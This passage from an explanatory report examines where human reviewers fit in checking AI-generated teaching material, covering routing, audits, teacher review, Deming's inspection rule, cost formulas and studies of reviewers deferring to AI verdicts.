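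The reviewer also never sees the flags that the judge model discards, so any genuine errors among them go unnoticed. Cristescu and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which would be easy to fix by showing reviewers some of the discarded flags. A simple confidence score could not replace the reviewer either, because the models' stated confidence overlapped a lot between correct flags, which averaged 0.62, and incorrect ones, which averaged 0.43.

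Another way to route items is to send a person the ones on which two automated checks disagree. *Knowledge graph validation by integrating LLMs and human-in-the-loop* (Tsaneva, Dessì and colleagues, 2025) compared this with several alternatives on the same data. The study concerns knowledge graphs, which are databases of short factual statements such as "natural language processing uses word segmentation". Although it did not cover teaching material, it is useful here because few studies directly compare model-only checking with checking that combines models and people.

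Software had extracted statements from computer science papers, and existing automated checks had accepted some and rejected others. The researchers tried nine ways of adding people, language models or both. The more realistic of their two experiments used 600 statements and four doctoral-level computer scientists as reviewers, who could consult the original papers. Earlier judgments by three senior researchers served as the correct answers.

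The results below are for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. The last column is the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted statements that are correct with the share of correct statements that the process accepts.

| Process | Statements people checked | Residual defect rate | Correct statements accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing automated checks | 0 | 27% | 77% | 75% |
| People check everything those checks accepted | 300 | 19% | 42% | 56% |
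| People decide when the language model disagrees with the existing checks | 75 | 25% | 83% | 79% |
| The language model decides when it disagrees | 0 | 26% | 85% | 79% |

When people checked every accepted statement, the residual defect rate fell from 27% to 19%, but the published rates imply that they rejected about 45% of the sound statements along with about two-thirds of the defective ones. These reviewers had less experience than the senior researchers, and some of the statements are hard for anyone to judge (one reads "information integration acquires patient address").

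Sending only the disagreements to people gave a much better balance with a quarter of the work. But letting the language model resolve them gave the same F1 score with no human work. The two methods also tied with GPT-4o, while human review scored one point higher with Llama 3.3.

The hybrid method's clearer win in the paper's summary comes from the larger experiment, on 3,600 statements, where the human version was ahead by two to four points. But the people were simulated. For each statement, the researchers picked one of the three original experts' judgments at random and compared it with the majority of the same three. This gives the simulated reviewer an unfair advantage, because the reviewer's own vote helps determine the correct answer.

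The finding by Tsaneva and colleagues means that human review of disputed items helps only if the reviewers judge those items better than the model does. It doesn't show that people add nothing to routing, since a mathematics teacher checking a question on fractions probably has a bigger advantage over a validator than these reviewers had. Any kind of routing also lets through defects that no check detects, which is a serious problem when models share the same mistaken assumptions.

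### A random sample

An *audit* is a human review of a random sample of items to estimate their quality. The auditor may see the same information about each item as someone reviewing every item would, but checks only a small share of them. The sample can stay about the same size when output grows tenfold, and it includes items that no validator flagged.

Oak National Academy, a publicly funded UK body that publishes free lessons, did something close to an audit for its lesson-planning assistant, Aila. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) reports how the team tested whether its LLM judge agreed with teachers. After the judge had scored 4,985 generated lessons against 24 criteria, the team asked 20 qualified teachers on Oak's staff, with an average of 14 years of experience, to rate randomly assigned quiz questions. The team used ratings from 19 of the teachers, covering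 311 questions.

The teachers rated only whether the wrong options were close enough to the right one to make students think. The judge was far too strict, scoring lower than the teacher on 75% of the questions, higher on 6% and the same on 19%. If Oak had used these scores to choose which questions to send for review, teachers would have received many that they considered fine. In the critical-thinking trial, most of the judges were more lenient than the expert, so a team can't assume that its own judge will be too strict or too lenient.

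Clark and colleagues used the teachers' reasons to rewrite the judge's prompt. Teachers disliked questions where, for instance, the right answer described a good quality and all the wrong ones described bad qualities. With the new prompt, the judge gave the same score as the teacher on 27% of the questions. But these were the same 311 questions that had shaped the prompt, so the improvement might be smaller on new ones. Only one teacher rated each question, which makes it hard to separate the judge's errors from differences of opinion among teachers.

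An audit is a good way to estimate how many defects get past the other checks, but it's a poor last line of defense because it leaves most of those defects in place. A reviewer who reads 50 of the 875 approved items in the earlier example can remove only the defects in those 50, and may well find one or none.

### The teacher, at the point of use

Aila also relies on the teacher as a reviewer. It takes the teacher through the lesson plan step by step, and they can change each part before moving on to the next. This probably makes it harder to accept a lesson without reading it. Clark and colleagues had 2,249 lessons that users created this way and 2,736 that Aila produced without a user, but they didn't report whether the lessons created with users were better.

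Dodona, an online platform for learning to program, gives the educator a similar role. When a student asks a question about their code, a language model drafts an answer, which an educator edits before sending. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, tested the drafts on 170 real questions from one university course. An expert wrote a reference answer to each question, and an LLM judge scored other answers from 0 to 5 by how well they covered the same points.

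The course's educators had answered 134 of these questions during the semester. Their answers averaged 2.9, and Gemini 3 Flash's averaged 3.3. Under the scoring guide, a 3 is good enough to show a student, and 65% of the educators' answers and 82% of the model's scored at least that. Educators reviewing the model's drafts would therefore need to correct about one in six, although about a third of their own answers scored below 3.

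That comparison is a little unfair to the educators, who were busy and could keep an answer short because the student could always ask again. The scores also depend on one expert's idea of a good answer. Spotting a bad answer may be easier than writing a good one, in which case the educators could still be useful reviewers. Van Mullem and colleagues leave the effect of the educator's check to future research.

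The best record of what teachers do with AI drafts comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025). It reports a trial in which Google and the British mathematics platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. When a student in the tutoring group got a question wrong, the platform started a chat with either a human tutor or LearnLM supervised by a tutor. The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, could approve, edit or replace each LearnLM message, and were supposed to change it until they would be happy to send it themselves.

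LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages. Tutors sent 74.4% of them unchanged, or 76.4% including those with only one or two characters changed, usually to delete an emoji. A later review of the edits found no harmful content and five factual errors, which the paper reports as 0.1% of all drafts.

After a supervised LearnLM session, students got the first question of the next topic right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so LearnLM's advantage is likely but not certain. This result is better evidence for the supervised system than the approval rate, although it can't separate the effect of the drafts from that of the tutors' corrections.

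### Why a high approval rate proves little

The approval rate alone doesn't measure the quality of the drafts, since tutors may approve a message because they missed what was wrong with it. If 24% of drafts need a change and tutors catch every one, they approve 76%. If 48% need a change and tutors catch only half of those, they still approve 76%, but almost a third of the messages they approve are defective.

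The count of five errors has the same weakness. All five were among the 926 messages that tutors edited or rewrote, because those were the messages searched for errors. Nobody seems to have checked the 2,691 that tutors sent unchanged, so the figure of 0.1% is based on the assumption that the tutors missed nothing. They may have missed very little, since they were experienced and the mathematics was fairly simple, but the trial did not measure how many errors they missed.

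The size of an edit is also a poor guide to how serious the error was. In one draft, LearnLM wrote that the student had given 2 as the highest common factor of 6 and 9, and the tutor changed the 2 to a 3. The edit corrected one of the five factual errors, but because it changed only one character, the message still counts toward the 76.4% that tutors sent with little or no editing.

Many edits, however, had nothing to do with errors. The most common reason, behind 44.3% of them, was pacing: LearnLM kept asking students to explain their reasoning after they had found the answer and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone. A low approval rate could therefore come from tutors who care a lot about style, even if the drafts are accurate.

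### Should the final check be left to teachers?

The pacing edits are the best argument for giving teachers the final check. A tutor could see that a particular student was losing patience, which no one reviewing messages a week earlier could have known. An earlier reviewer also couldn't know what a class covered yesterday, or that a word problem about a house fire would go to a student whose home had just burned down.

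The main argument against having a person approve every message is the time it takes. To see how much work tutors save by supervising LearnLM's drafts, the LearnLM Team and Eedi ran a small simulation after the trial, with some of the tutors playing students. Tutors handled 3.5 conversations at once with the drafts and 2.3 without them, but each conversation took longer. Overall, they completed an estimated 41 sessions an hour instead of 35, or about 16% more. If a person has to approve every message, their time still limits how many students the system can serve. A tutor with more conversations open may also read each draft less carefully.

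The work of teacher review grows with the number of teachers as well as the number of items. If 300 teachers each spend ten minutes checking the same lesson, they spend 50 hours in total, while one reviewer at the publisher could have checked it thoroughly in two hours. When a teacher finds a mistake, the correction helps only that teacher's students unless there is an easy way to report it.

Reviewers also need subject knowledge. A teacher who uses AI for a lesson on an unfamiliar topic is the most likely to need the help and the least likely to notice an error. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens, but the studies contain some hints. Oak had to discard one teacher's ratings as unreliable because Oak had assigned questions without separating primary from secondary expertise. In the Eedi trial, one tutor said that LearnLM had explained certain topics better than she probably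 could have, which suggests that she would have had trouble finding fault with those explanations.

Teachers are therefore well placed to decide whether an item suits their students, but much less able to guarantee that its answer key is right. A publisher that leaves both jobs to teachers is relying on checks that many of them won't have time to make.

### After release

Once students have used an item, their answers can reveal problems that every reviewer missed. Duolingo checks for *differential item functioning* by comparing people of similar ability from different groups, such as speakers of two different first languages, and flags an item if one group does worse on it than expected. Burstein and colleagues report that Duolingo sends flagged items back for another fairness and bias review. The reviewer then has evidence that the item may be unfair, but the evidence doesn't show what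 might be unfair about it.

Software can compute the statistics for thousands of items, so the amount of human work depends mainly on how many items are flagged. But the method needs many answers to each item. A national test collects them quickly, while a worksheet for one class or a practice problem that a tutoring program writes for a single student never will. Differential item functioning also can't detect a defect that affects every group equally, such as a question that confuses everyone. Answers also provide little evidence about a poor explanation that students skipped.

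A complaint from a single reader can reveal an error without any statistics, as with the student at Farnsley who noticed the map. Readers are more likely to report errors that are easy to see, so a wrong answer key can go unreported for a long time.

### The positions compared

A team can combine these positions. At Duolingo, specialists write the specifications, reviewers read the items, and analysts study the answers.

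| Position | What the reviewer sees | Best suited to | Work grows with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and prompts | Instructions and perhaps trial outputs | Faults that recur, such as the wrong level | New courses and item types | Misses one-off errors, and its own mistakes spread to every item |
| Every approved item | The complete item | Wrong answers, ambiguity, bias within an item | Number of approved items | A lot of reading for each defect found |
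| Flagged items | The item or passage, often with the reason for the flag | Faults that checks can detect but not settle | Number of flags | Never sees defects that no check flagged |
| Random sample | A few complete items | Estimating quality and testing the other checks | Precision needed, more than output | Leaves most defects in place |
| Teacher at the point of use | The item, with knowledge of the class | Pacing, tone and fit with the class | Number of items and of teachers using them | Little time, and sometimes little knowledge of the subject |
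| After release | Complaints and students' answers | Unfair or misleading items that readers missed | Number of complaints and flags | Students have already used the item |

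## How much human review is worth its cost?

Reading every approved item catches more defects than reading a few of them, but it takes longer. Whether it is worth the cost depends on how many approved items are defective, how many of those defects the reviewer catches, how much a review costs, and how much harm a missed defect does.

### The cost of a review and the loss from an escape

Suppose a generator drafts *N* items and a share *p* of them are defective. The validator catches a share *s* of the defective items and wrongly rejects a share *f* of the sound ones. With these letters, which leave *c* free to stand for a cost, the earlier formula for the residual defect rate *q* becomes

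*q* = *p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

A reviewer then reads a share *r* of the approved items, chosen at random, and catches a share *h* of the defects among them. That removes a share *rh* of the *Np*(1 − *s*) defects that the validator missed, which leaves

escapes = *Np*(1 − *s*)(1 − *rh*)

Let *c* be the cost of reviewing one item and *L* the loss from one escape, in the same unit. An approved item has a probability *q* of being defective, and the reviewer has a probability *h* of catching the defect if there is one. Each review therefore saves *hqL* on average, and it pays when

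*hqL* > *c*, or equivalently *L* > *c* / (*hq*)

For example, if *p* = 0.2, *s* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.1, then 200 of 1,000 drafts are defective, and the validator catches 160 of them and misses 40. Of the 800 sound drafts, it rejects 80 and approves 720. The 760 approved drafts therefore include 40 defective ones, so *q* is about 5.3%.

If a reviewer catches 60% of defects and spends two minutes on each item, reading all 760 items takes 1,520 minutes, or just over 25 hours. The reviewer catches 24 defects and misses 16. That is about 63 minutes of reading per defect caught, so full review is worthwhile if a missed defect does more harm than about 63 minutes of the reviewer's time is worth.

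In a class of 30, that is about two minutes per student. A wrong answer key could easily waste that much time, even before counting the students who go on believing the wrong answer. This comparison values a student's minute the same as a reviewer's, which a publisher that pays its reviewers may not accept. But *L* grows with the number of students who see the item, while *c* stays the same. A defect that takes one minute from each student wastes 10,000 minutes in a textbook with 10,000 readers, but only one minute in a practice problem that a tutoring program writes for a single child.

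Nobody can calculate *L* exactly. Deming (1975) described the same difficulty with factory goods in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*: "No dollar-value can be placed on the unhappiness of a customer". But a publisher only has to decide whether *L* is above or below 63 minutes, which is often much easier.

### Deming's all-or-none rule

When the reviewer picks items at random, every review has the same expected saving and the same cost. The cheapest choice is therefore to review all 760 items or none, unless *L* is exactly at the break-even point, where every choice costs the same.

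Deming gave this rule for factories in *Out of the Crisis*. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a quality-control newsletter from SPC for Excel, explains it with two costs. Inspecting one incoming part costs *k*₁, and repairing the finished product if a bad part gets into it costs *k*₂. A company should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below.

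One of Deming's examples is a television maker that tested every integrated circuit it bought. Testing a circuit cost $0.30 and repairing a set cost $30, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of the circuits were defective, and with 60 circuits in each television, the needless testing cost almost $18 per set. In a department store, by contrast, checking a transaction cost $0.25 and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked every transaction.

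With a perfect reviewer (*h* = 1), the rule for generated items is the same as Deming's, and review is worth its cost when *q* is above *c*/*L*. But Deming's rule assumes that the company tests the finished product before shipping it, and that a bad part always makes the product fail. The television maker can look up *k*₂ in its repair records. A publisher has no such final test, so students bear the loss from a missed defect and nobody records it.

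Deming hoped that companies would improve their processes until they no longer needed to inspect everything. He described a small shoe manufacturer whose workers kept having to rethread their sewing machines because the owner had bought cheap thread. The owner blamed the workers, and the lost machine time cost hundreds of times what the thread saved. A bad prompt can do similar damage. If a better prompt halves the generator's defect rate to 10%, only 20 defects escape with no human review, almost as few as remain after 25 hours of reading in the original example.

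### Routing and Chow's rule

The all-or-none rule assumes that nothing distinguishes one approved item from another. Suppose a score separates the 760 items into 160 doubtful ones with 30 defects and 600 safer ones with 10. The residual defect rate is 18.75% in the doubtful group and about 1.7% in the safer group. With the same reviewer, review is worthwhile when *L* exceeds about 18 minutes for the doubtful items and about 200 minutes for the rest.

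The table compares four policies, with all costs in minutes:

| Policy | Review cost | Escapes | Total cost if *L* = 50 | Total cost if *L* = 100 | Total cost if *L* = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | 0 | 40 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| Review 160 items at random | 320 | about 35 | 2,067 | 3,815 | 10,804 |
| Review the 160 doubtful items | 320 | 22 | 1,420 | 2,520 | 6,920 |
| Review all 760 | 1,520 | 16 | 2,320 | 3,120 | 6,320 |

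In 320 minutes, the reviewer catches 18 defects by checking the doubtful items, or about five by checking a random sample. When *L* is 50, reviewing everything costs more than reviewing nothing, and routing only the doubtful items to the reviewer costs less than either. Reviewing everything is the best policy only when *L* exceeds 200.

A publisher that can't estimate *L* even roughly can set a quality target instead. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, recommends choosing the cheapest form of oversight that meets a reliability target, with human review counted as part of the system. Suppose that at most 3% of released items may be defective, and that reviewers reject no sound items. Reviewing the 160 doubtful items just meets the target. Meeting it with a random sample would require reviewing about 560 items, which takes almost 19 hours instead of five and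 a half. This reviewer can't meet a 2% target, because even full review leaves about 2.2% of released items defective.

The theory behind routing goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which worked out when a pattern recognition system should decline to classify a case. The literature calls this "rejecting" the case, which means leaving it undecided, often for a person to review. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state the rule formally in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*. If an error costs 1 and declining costs 0.2, the system should decide by itself only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

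A reviewer should read a generated item when that item's probability of being defective is above *c*/(*hL*). With *L* at 100, the threshold is 3.3%. Deming's rule is the special case in which every item has the same probability of being defective.

Those probabilities are hard to get. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey from 2021, warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* reached a similar conclusion and proposed a separate threshold for each class, which worked better on satellite and other remote-sensing images. A content team could likewise set separate thresholds for algebra questions and reading passages. It would first need to know what share of the items at each score are defective, since an LLM judge that rates an item 0.9 may be right much less than 90% of the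 time.

A score can also rank items better and still make routing more expensive. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) found this in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, a study of river temperatures, so applying it to teaching material is an extrapolation. A classifier used weather and river flow to predict whether the water would be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day. Missing a warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm cost three and an expert review cost one. If the expert was always right, a "safe" prediction therefore needed review when it had more than a 1% chance of being wrong, and a "warm" prediction when it had more than a 33% chance.

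Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict the classifier's errors. It ranked errors slightly better than the classifier's own confidence did, with an AUC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it sent 44% of days to the expert instead of 31%, and the total cost per day rose from 0.416 to 0.567. The second model had to estimate whether the risk of an error was above or below 1% after training on only 1,195 days, and the classifier was wrong on about 8% of those. A publisher with a very large *L* has the same problem, because its threshold will also be a small probability, and risks that small are hard to estimate.

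An automated check can also meet its overall target and still fail on rare defects. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) tested conformal prediction on 15 datasets from fields such as credit scoring and fraud detection. This method gives a set of possible labels that should include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A case went to a person unless the set contained exactly one label. The standard method met its overall target, but in the worst cases it included the right label for less than 1% of the rare class. Setting the target separately for each class raised the rare class's coverage by about 62 percentage points on average.

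Defective items are also rare, so a routing score may reach 95% accuracy on approved items by classifying nearly all of them as sound.

Singh and colleagues also reverse the break-even calculation to find the longest that a review should take. In the example with *L* at 50, a publisher should spend at most 5.6 minutes on each doubtful item and half a minute on each of the others.

### Why some sampling is useful even when review doesn't pay

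The rule depends on *q*, which the publisher doesn't know and can change. SPC for Excel cautions that even under "no inspection" in Deming's rule, a company still has to inspect enough incoming parts to know that the supplier's process is in *statistical control*, meaning its defect rate varies only by chance. Papadakis, a quality supervisor who applied the rule to manufacturing, likewise calls continuous monitoring a critical assumption. In several of his examples, the process never improved enough to stop inspecting every part.

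The quality of generated content is unlikely to stay stable for long, because a provider may update its model, someone may edit the prompt, or the publisher may move from fractions to geometry.

Suppose *L* is 50, so the break-even value of *q* is about 6.7%. While *q* is 5.3%, the publisher is right not to review. Then a model update doubles the generator's defect rate to 40%. The validator now approves 80 defective items and 540 sound ones, and *q* rises to 12.9%. Reading all 620 would take 1,240 minutes and prevent 48 escapes, worth 2,400 minutes. A publisher that doesn't notice the change and continues to skip review loses a net 1,160 minutes on every 1,000 drafts.

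Reading 30 random items from each batch takes one hour. The reviewer would find about one defect in an ordinary batch and two or three after the update. One batch wouldn't be enough to establish that the defect rate had risen, but several in a row probably would be. The sample is worth the hour because it gives information about the items that nobody reads, a benefit that *hqL* doesn't include.

*Acceptance sampling* uses a random sample to decide whether to accept or reject a whole batch. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, from the US standards institute NIST, describes how the military used it to test bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet meant firing it, so inspectors couldn't test them all, but testing none could have been disastrous in battle. They fired a sample and accepted or rejected the batch based on the result. A publisher could do the same with a batch of 760 approved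 items by reading 50 and holding back the whole batch if it finds, say, three defects.

This is less reliable than it sounds when the sample is small. If 40 of the 760 items are defective, a perfect reviewer checking a sample of 50 would find no defects about one time in 16. A reviewer who catches 60% of defects would find none about one time in five. NIST also notes that the main purpose of such a plan is to decide about the batch, not to estimate its quality.

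According to Baudin (2017), who writes about manufacturing, Deming thought acceptance sampling wasted money and guaranteed that some customers would get defective products. If every batch has the same defect rate, he was right, because only chance determines which batches are accepted. Sampling becomes useful when some batches are much worse than others, which seems likely with generated content.

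Harold Dodge, who helped develop acceptance sampling, recommended inspecting more when the feature matters more and less when quality has been good. For a publisher, this could mean reading every item of a new type at first, then only a small sample once *q* has stayed below the break-even point for a while. The river study similarly sent any day with unfamiliar conditions to the expert. On ten new rivers and sites, every day counted as unfamiliar. Reviewing everything was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but only if the expert made no mistakes and had unlimited time.

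### How long reviews take

The two minutes in the example are an assumption, and few studies have measured the real figure. The most detailed record comes from *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025). ChatGPT-4o wrote 100 questions in the format of a Hong Kong emergency medicine exam, 26 experts wrote another 100, and everyone involved logged their time.

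| Stage | ChatGPT-4o questions (person-hours) | Human questions (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Editing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24.5 | 96 |

Six specialists reviewed the generated questions, which took nine minutes per question in total, or about 90 seconds each if all six read every question. Nearly all the savings came from the writing, so review grew from 18% of the work to 61%. The reviewers found factual errors in 6% of the generated questions and 4% of the human-written ones. They judged 14% of the generated questions and 1% of the human-written ones to be at the wrong level. Setting *c* to nine minutes raises the break-even loss for full review in the example from 63 minutes to 285.

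Two other studies timed slightly different work. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education*, a pilot study, lecturers reviewed and amended AI feedback on 20 short-answer quizzes in 2.8 minutes each, compared with about 8.5 minutes to mark a quiz from scratch. In *Should There be a Teacher In-the-Loop?* (2026), middle school teachers wrote 143 problems with ChatGPT, spending about four minutes and four prompts on each. That time includes writing as well as checking.

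Some reported review times were assumed or set by researchers rather than measured. *Edhivo* (2026), which describes an assessment platform for universities, estimates that an instructor saves 25 minutes per assessment after allowing five minutes to review what the AI wrote, but nobody timed the five minutes. In the lab study in *REVA* (2025), researchers gave instructors 20 minutes to validate 30 pieces of AI feedback on students' code, or 40 seconds each.

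If the reviewer has to solve the problem, review time depends mostly on the problem. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) collected estimates of how long people take to answer questions from AI benchmarks. A grade-school word problem takes about 3.7 minutes, a question from a hard American mathematics competition about 12, and a graduate-level science question more than 30 for a skilled person from another field. A single value of *c* for a whole catalog is therefore likely to be badly wrong for some of it.

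Even less data exist on monetary cost. *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools* in health education cites one study in which writing clinical scenarios with AI cost £652 instead of £1,530, but that is the cost of drafting, not review. None of these figures comes from people reviewing items that a validator had already approved. Those reviews might go faster because the obvious faults are gone, or slower because the remaining faults are hard to see.

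### What the model leaves out

The model gives every escape the same loss, but manufacturers usually distinguish between defects by severity. ASTM's *E2762-10* (2010), an industrial standard, calls a defect major if it is likely to make the product fail or be much less usable, and minor if it has little effect on use. In the pharmacology pilot, lecturers amended eight of the 20 feedback files. Four had major faults, typically the omission of a critical side effect or a reason not to give a drug, and four had minor ones, such as overrating a student's performance.

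Whether review is worthwhile can depend on which faults count. Teachers found some fault with 13.5% of the exercises in the study by Beauchesne and colleagues, but factual errors in only 2.2%. If a review takes two minutes and catches 60% of faults, the break-even loss per fault is about 25 minutes when every fault counts and about 150 minutes when only factual errors do.

A reviewer's overall catch rate can also be misleading. Suppose that 10 of the 40 defects are wrong answer keys that each cause a loss of 150 minutes, and the other 30 are clumsy sentences that each cause a loss of 10 minutes. A reviewer who catches 60% of both kinds prevents 1,080 minutes of loss. Another reviewer catches 80% of the clumsy sentences but only 40% of the wrong keys. This second reviewer has a higher overall catch rate, 70%, but prevents only 840 minutes of loss.

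Rejected items, including sound ones rejected by mistake, also take time to replace. If each replacement takes *v* minutes, review is worthwhile when *hqL* is greater than *c* plus *v* times the share of items the reviewer rejects. If a replacement takes ten minutes and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound items, the break-even loss for full review rises from 63 minutes to about 88. It rises to about 208 if the reviewer wrongly rejects 45% of sound items, as the doctoral-level reviewers did in the knowledge graph study by Tsaneva and colleagues.

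Replacing a rejected question used to be far more expensive. *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education* cites estimates of $1,500 to $2,500 for one conventionally written medical question. Generated drafts are much cheaper, so strict reviewers and validators are easier to afford.

Reviewers who edit items can also introduce defects. If they do so in a share *e* of the sound items, the saving per review falls from *hqL* to [*hq* − *e*(1 − *q*)]*L*. In the example, the saving reaches zero when *e* is about 3.3%, or one sound item in 30. At that rate, reviewers add as many defects as they remove, so full review wastes time however large *L* is. Among the 160 doubtful items, where defects are more common, reviewers could introduce defects into almost one sound item in seven before the benefit disappeared.

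Yu and colleagues prove that sending a group of cases to a reviewer makes the decisions more accurate only if the reviewer is right more often than the machine on that group. The validator's approval is correct for 94.7% of the 760 items, so full review by someone who is right 90% of the time would make the verdicts less accurate overall. It could still be worthwhile if escapes do much more harm than false rejections. For the doubtful items, the validator is right only 81% of the time, so the same reviewer would improve accuracy.

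Finally, the model treats *h* as fixed for each reviewer, but it may depend on how good the validator is and whether the reviewer sees its result. If seeing that an item has passed lowers the catch rate from 60% to 20%, the reviewer catches eight defects instead of 24 in the same 25 hours of reading, and the break-even loss triples to 190 minutes.

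## Do reviewers catch errors in work that a model has already judged?

The drop from 60% to 20% was an assumption, and the real effect of showing reviewers a verdict could be much smaller. The size of the effect depends on why a verdict would change their judgment.

Suppose the fractions question reaches a reviewer with 3/32 still marked as the answer and the word "passed" beside it. The reviewer may assume the item is sound because of *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one meets. This would also happen if a colleague had passed the item, but the reviewer may defer to the verdict more because it came from an AI. Even a reviewer with no opinion of the validator may agree when tired, because accepting the item takes one click, while rejecting it means finding the fault, explaining it and perhaps fixing it.

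To measure the whole effect of a verdict, researchers have to compare people who see one with people who don't. To isolate deference to AI, they have to show the same verdict under human and AI labels, and to isolate the effect of effort, they have to vary how much work it takes to disagree. None of the studies below does all three, and most are about grading or checking data, so applying their findings to generated items is an extrapolation.

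The older research found both too much trust in machines and too little. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, trace anchoring to a 1974 paper by Tversky and Kahneman. Survey researchers found a similar problem when one person checked another's coding of survey answers. Lyberg and colleagues (2012) listed reasons why these checkers make mistakes, including trust in the source and the wish to save mental effort. Fort and Sagot (2010) studied people correcting grammatical labels that software had assigned, and found that their errors were more systematic than those of people who labeled text from scratch. Goddard and colleagues (2014) tested what influences automation bias. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described its opposite, *algorithm aversion*, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake avoid it even when it does better than humans.

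### Judging with and without a verdict

One education study, *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025), compares people's judgments with and without an AI verdict. In it, 95 people judged whether tutors had praised a student well. Good praise had to be specific and connect the student's success to effort, so "good job" was not enough. Forty-seven participants were trained tutors, and 48 came from Prolific, a website where people do paid online tasks. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had already decided the correct answers.

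Each participant judged 20 responses with no help and 20 in each of four conditions that showed a verdict from GPT-4, with or without an explanation. In every set of 20, GPT-4 was right about 16 and wrong about four. The table compares the unaided condition with the one that showed only the verdict:

| | Tutors, no verdict | Tutors, verdict | Others, no verdict | Others, verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
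| Wrong where GPT-4 was wrong | 52% | 66% | 54% | 76% |
| Wrong where GPT-4 was right | 25% | 21% | 22% | 13% |
| Right overall | 70% | 70% | 71% | 74% |

Seeing the verdict made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Overall accuracy barely changed for the tutors and rose a little for the others. Both groups did worse than GPT-4 alone, which was right 80% of the time.

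The first row matters most because a reviewer of approved items is there to catch the validator's mistakes. The tutors judged 48% of GPT-4's problem cases correctly without a verdict but only 34% with one. The other participants' accuracy fell from 46% to 24%.

The same row shows that the responses GPT-4 misjudged were also harder for the tutors. Even when they saw no verdict, the tutors were wrong about 52% of those responses, compared with 25% of the rest. A publisher whose reviewers miss half of the defects in approved items therefore can't conclude that seeing the word "passed" caused the misses.

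In each set, GPT-4 wrongly rejected good praise three times and wrongly passed bad praise once. The results are therefore mostly about wrong rejections, while a reviewer of approved items has to catch wrong passes. The researchers also made sure the first five verdicts were correct so that people wouldn't lose confidence in the AI, which may have made them more trusting.

Adding written reasoning to GPT-4's verdict made people follow the verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong. When GPT-4 was wrong and gave reasoning, the tutors erred 75% of the time and the other participants 80%. The reasoning also increased the time per response from six or seven seconds to around 10 to 12, with no significant gain in accuracy.

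*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found a similar effect in a different task. In the study, 977 people decided which research abstracts belonged in a literature review. Some saw an AI recommend the abstracts, some saw it disapprove of them, and some saw no AI opinion. The AI's opinion consistently biased decisions among Western graduate students, Asian graduates and Western professionals.

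The researchers also varied whether an abstract appeared with the name of a prestigious journal. Prestige made little difference, except that it led people to include more irrelevant abstracts. A journal's name isn't an opinion about whether an abstract fits a particular review, so this result doesn't show that people defer to AI more than to human authority. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses how education researchers label their data, cites further evidence that a model's wrong labels can make human coders less accurate.

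### The same score from a colleague or an algorithm

None of those experiments compared an AI's verdict with the same verdict from a person. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did, with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject, with five answers and a list marking each one right or wrong. The work came with an incorrect score of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the student had four answers right and deserved an 8, so the score was too harsh. For the rest, the student had one right and deserved a 2, so the score was too lenient. The researchers also randomized whether the score appeared to come from a colleague or an algorithm. The teachers then gave their own grade.

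The researchers measured how far each teacher's grade was from the fair one. A teacher who kept the 5 would be off by three points.

| | Average gap, colleague's score | Average gap, algorithm's score | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score too harsh | 1.39 | 1.59 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Score too lenient | 1.94 | 1.82 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

When the score was too harsh, teachers stayed further from the fair grade if they thought an algorithm had given it. Goulas and colleagues report that this distance was 22% larger in a regression that adjusts for factors such as the teacher's subject, region and experience. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. Because the labels were random, both figures estimate the same effect, and it seems safest to say that the label increased the distance by between a seventh and a quarter.

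The label made no significant difference for lenient scores, but the interval is wide and includes an increase of 0.4 points, which would be larger than the effect for harsh scores. In a combined analysis, though, the label mattered more for harsh scores than for lenient ones.

Most of the gap was there under either label. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's grading were still off by 1.39 points on average, even though they only had to count the right answers on a list. Anchoring probably explains a good part of this, but we can't tell how much because no teachers graded the work without seeing a score first. Some may also have given credit for effort or used their own point values.

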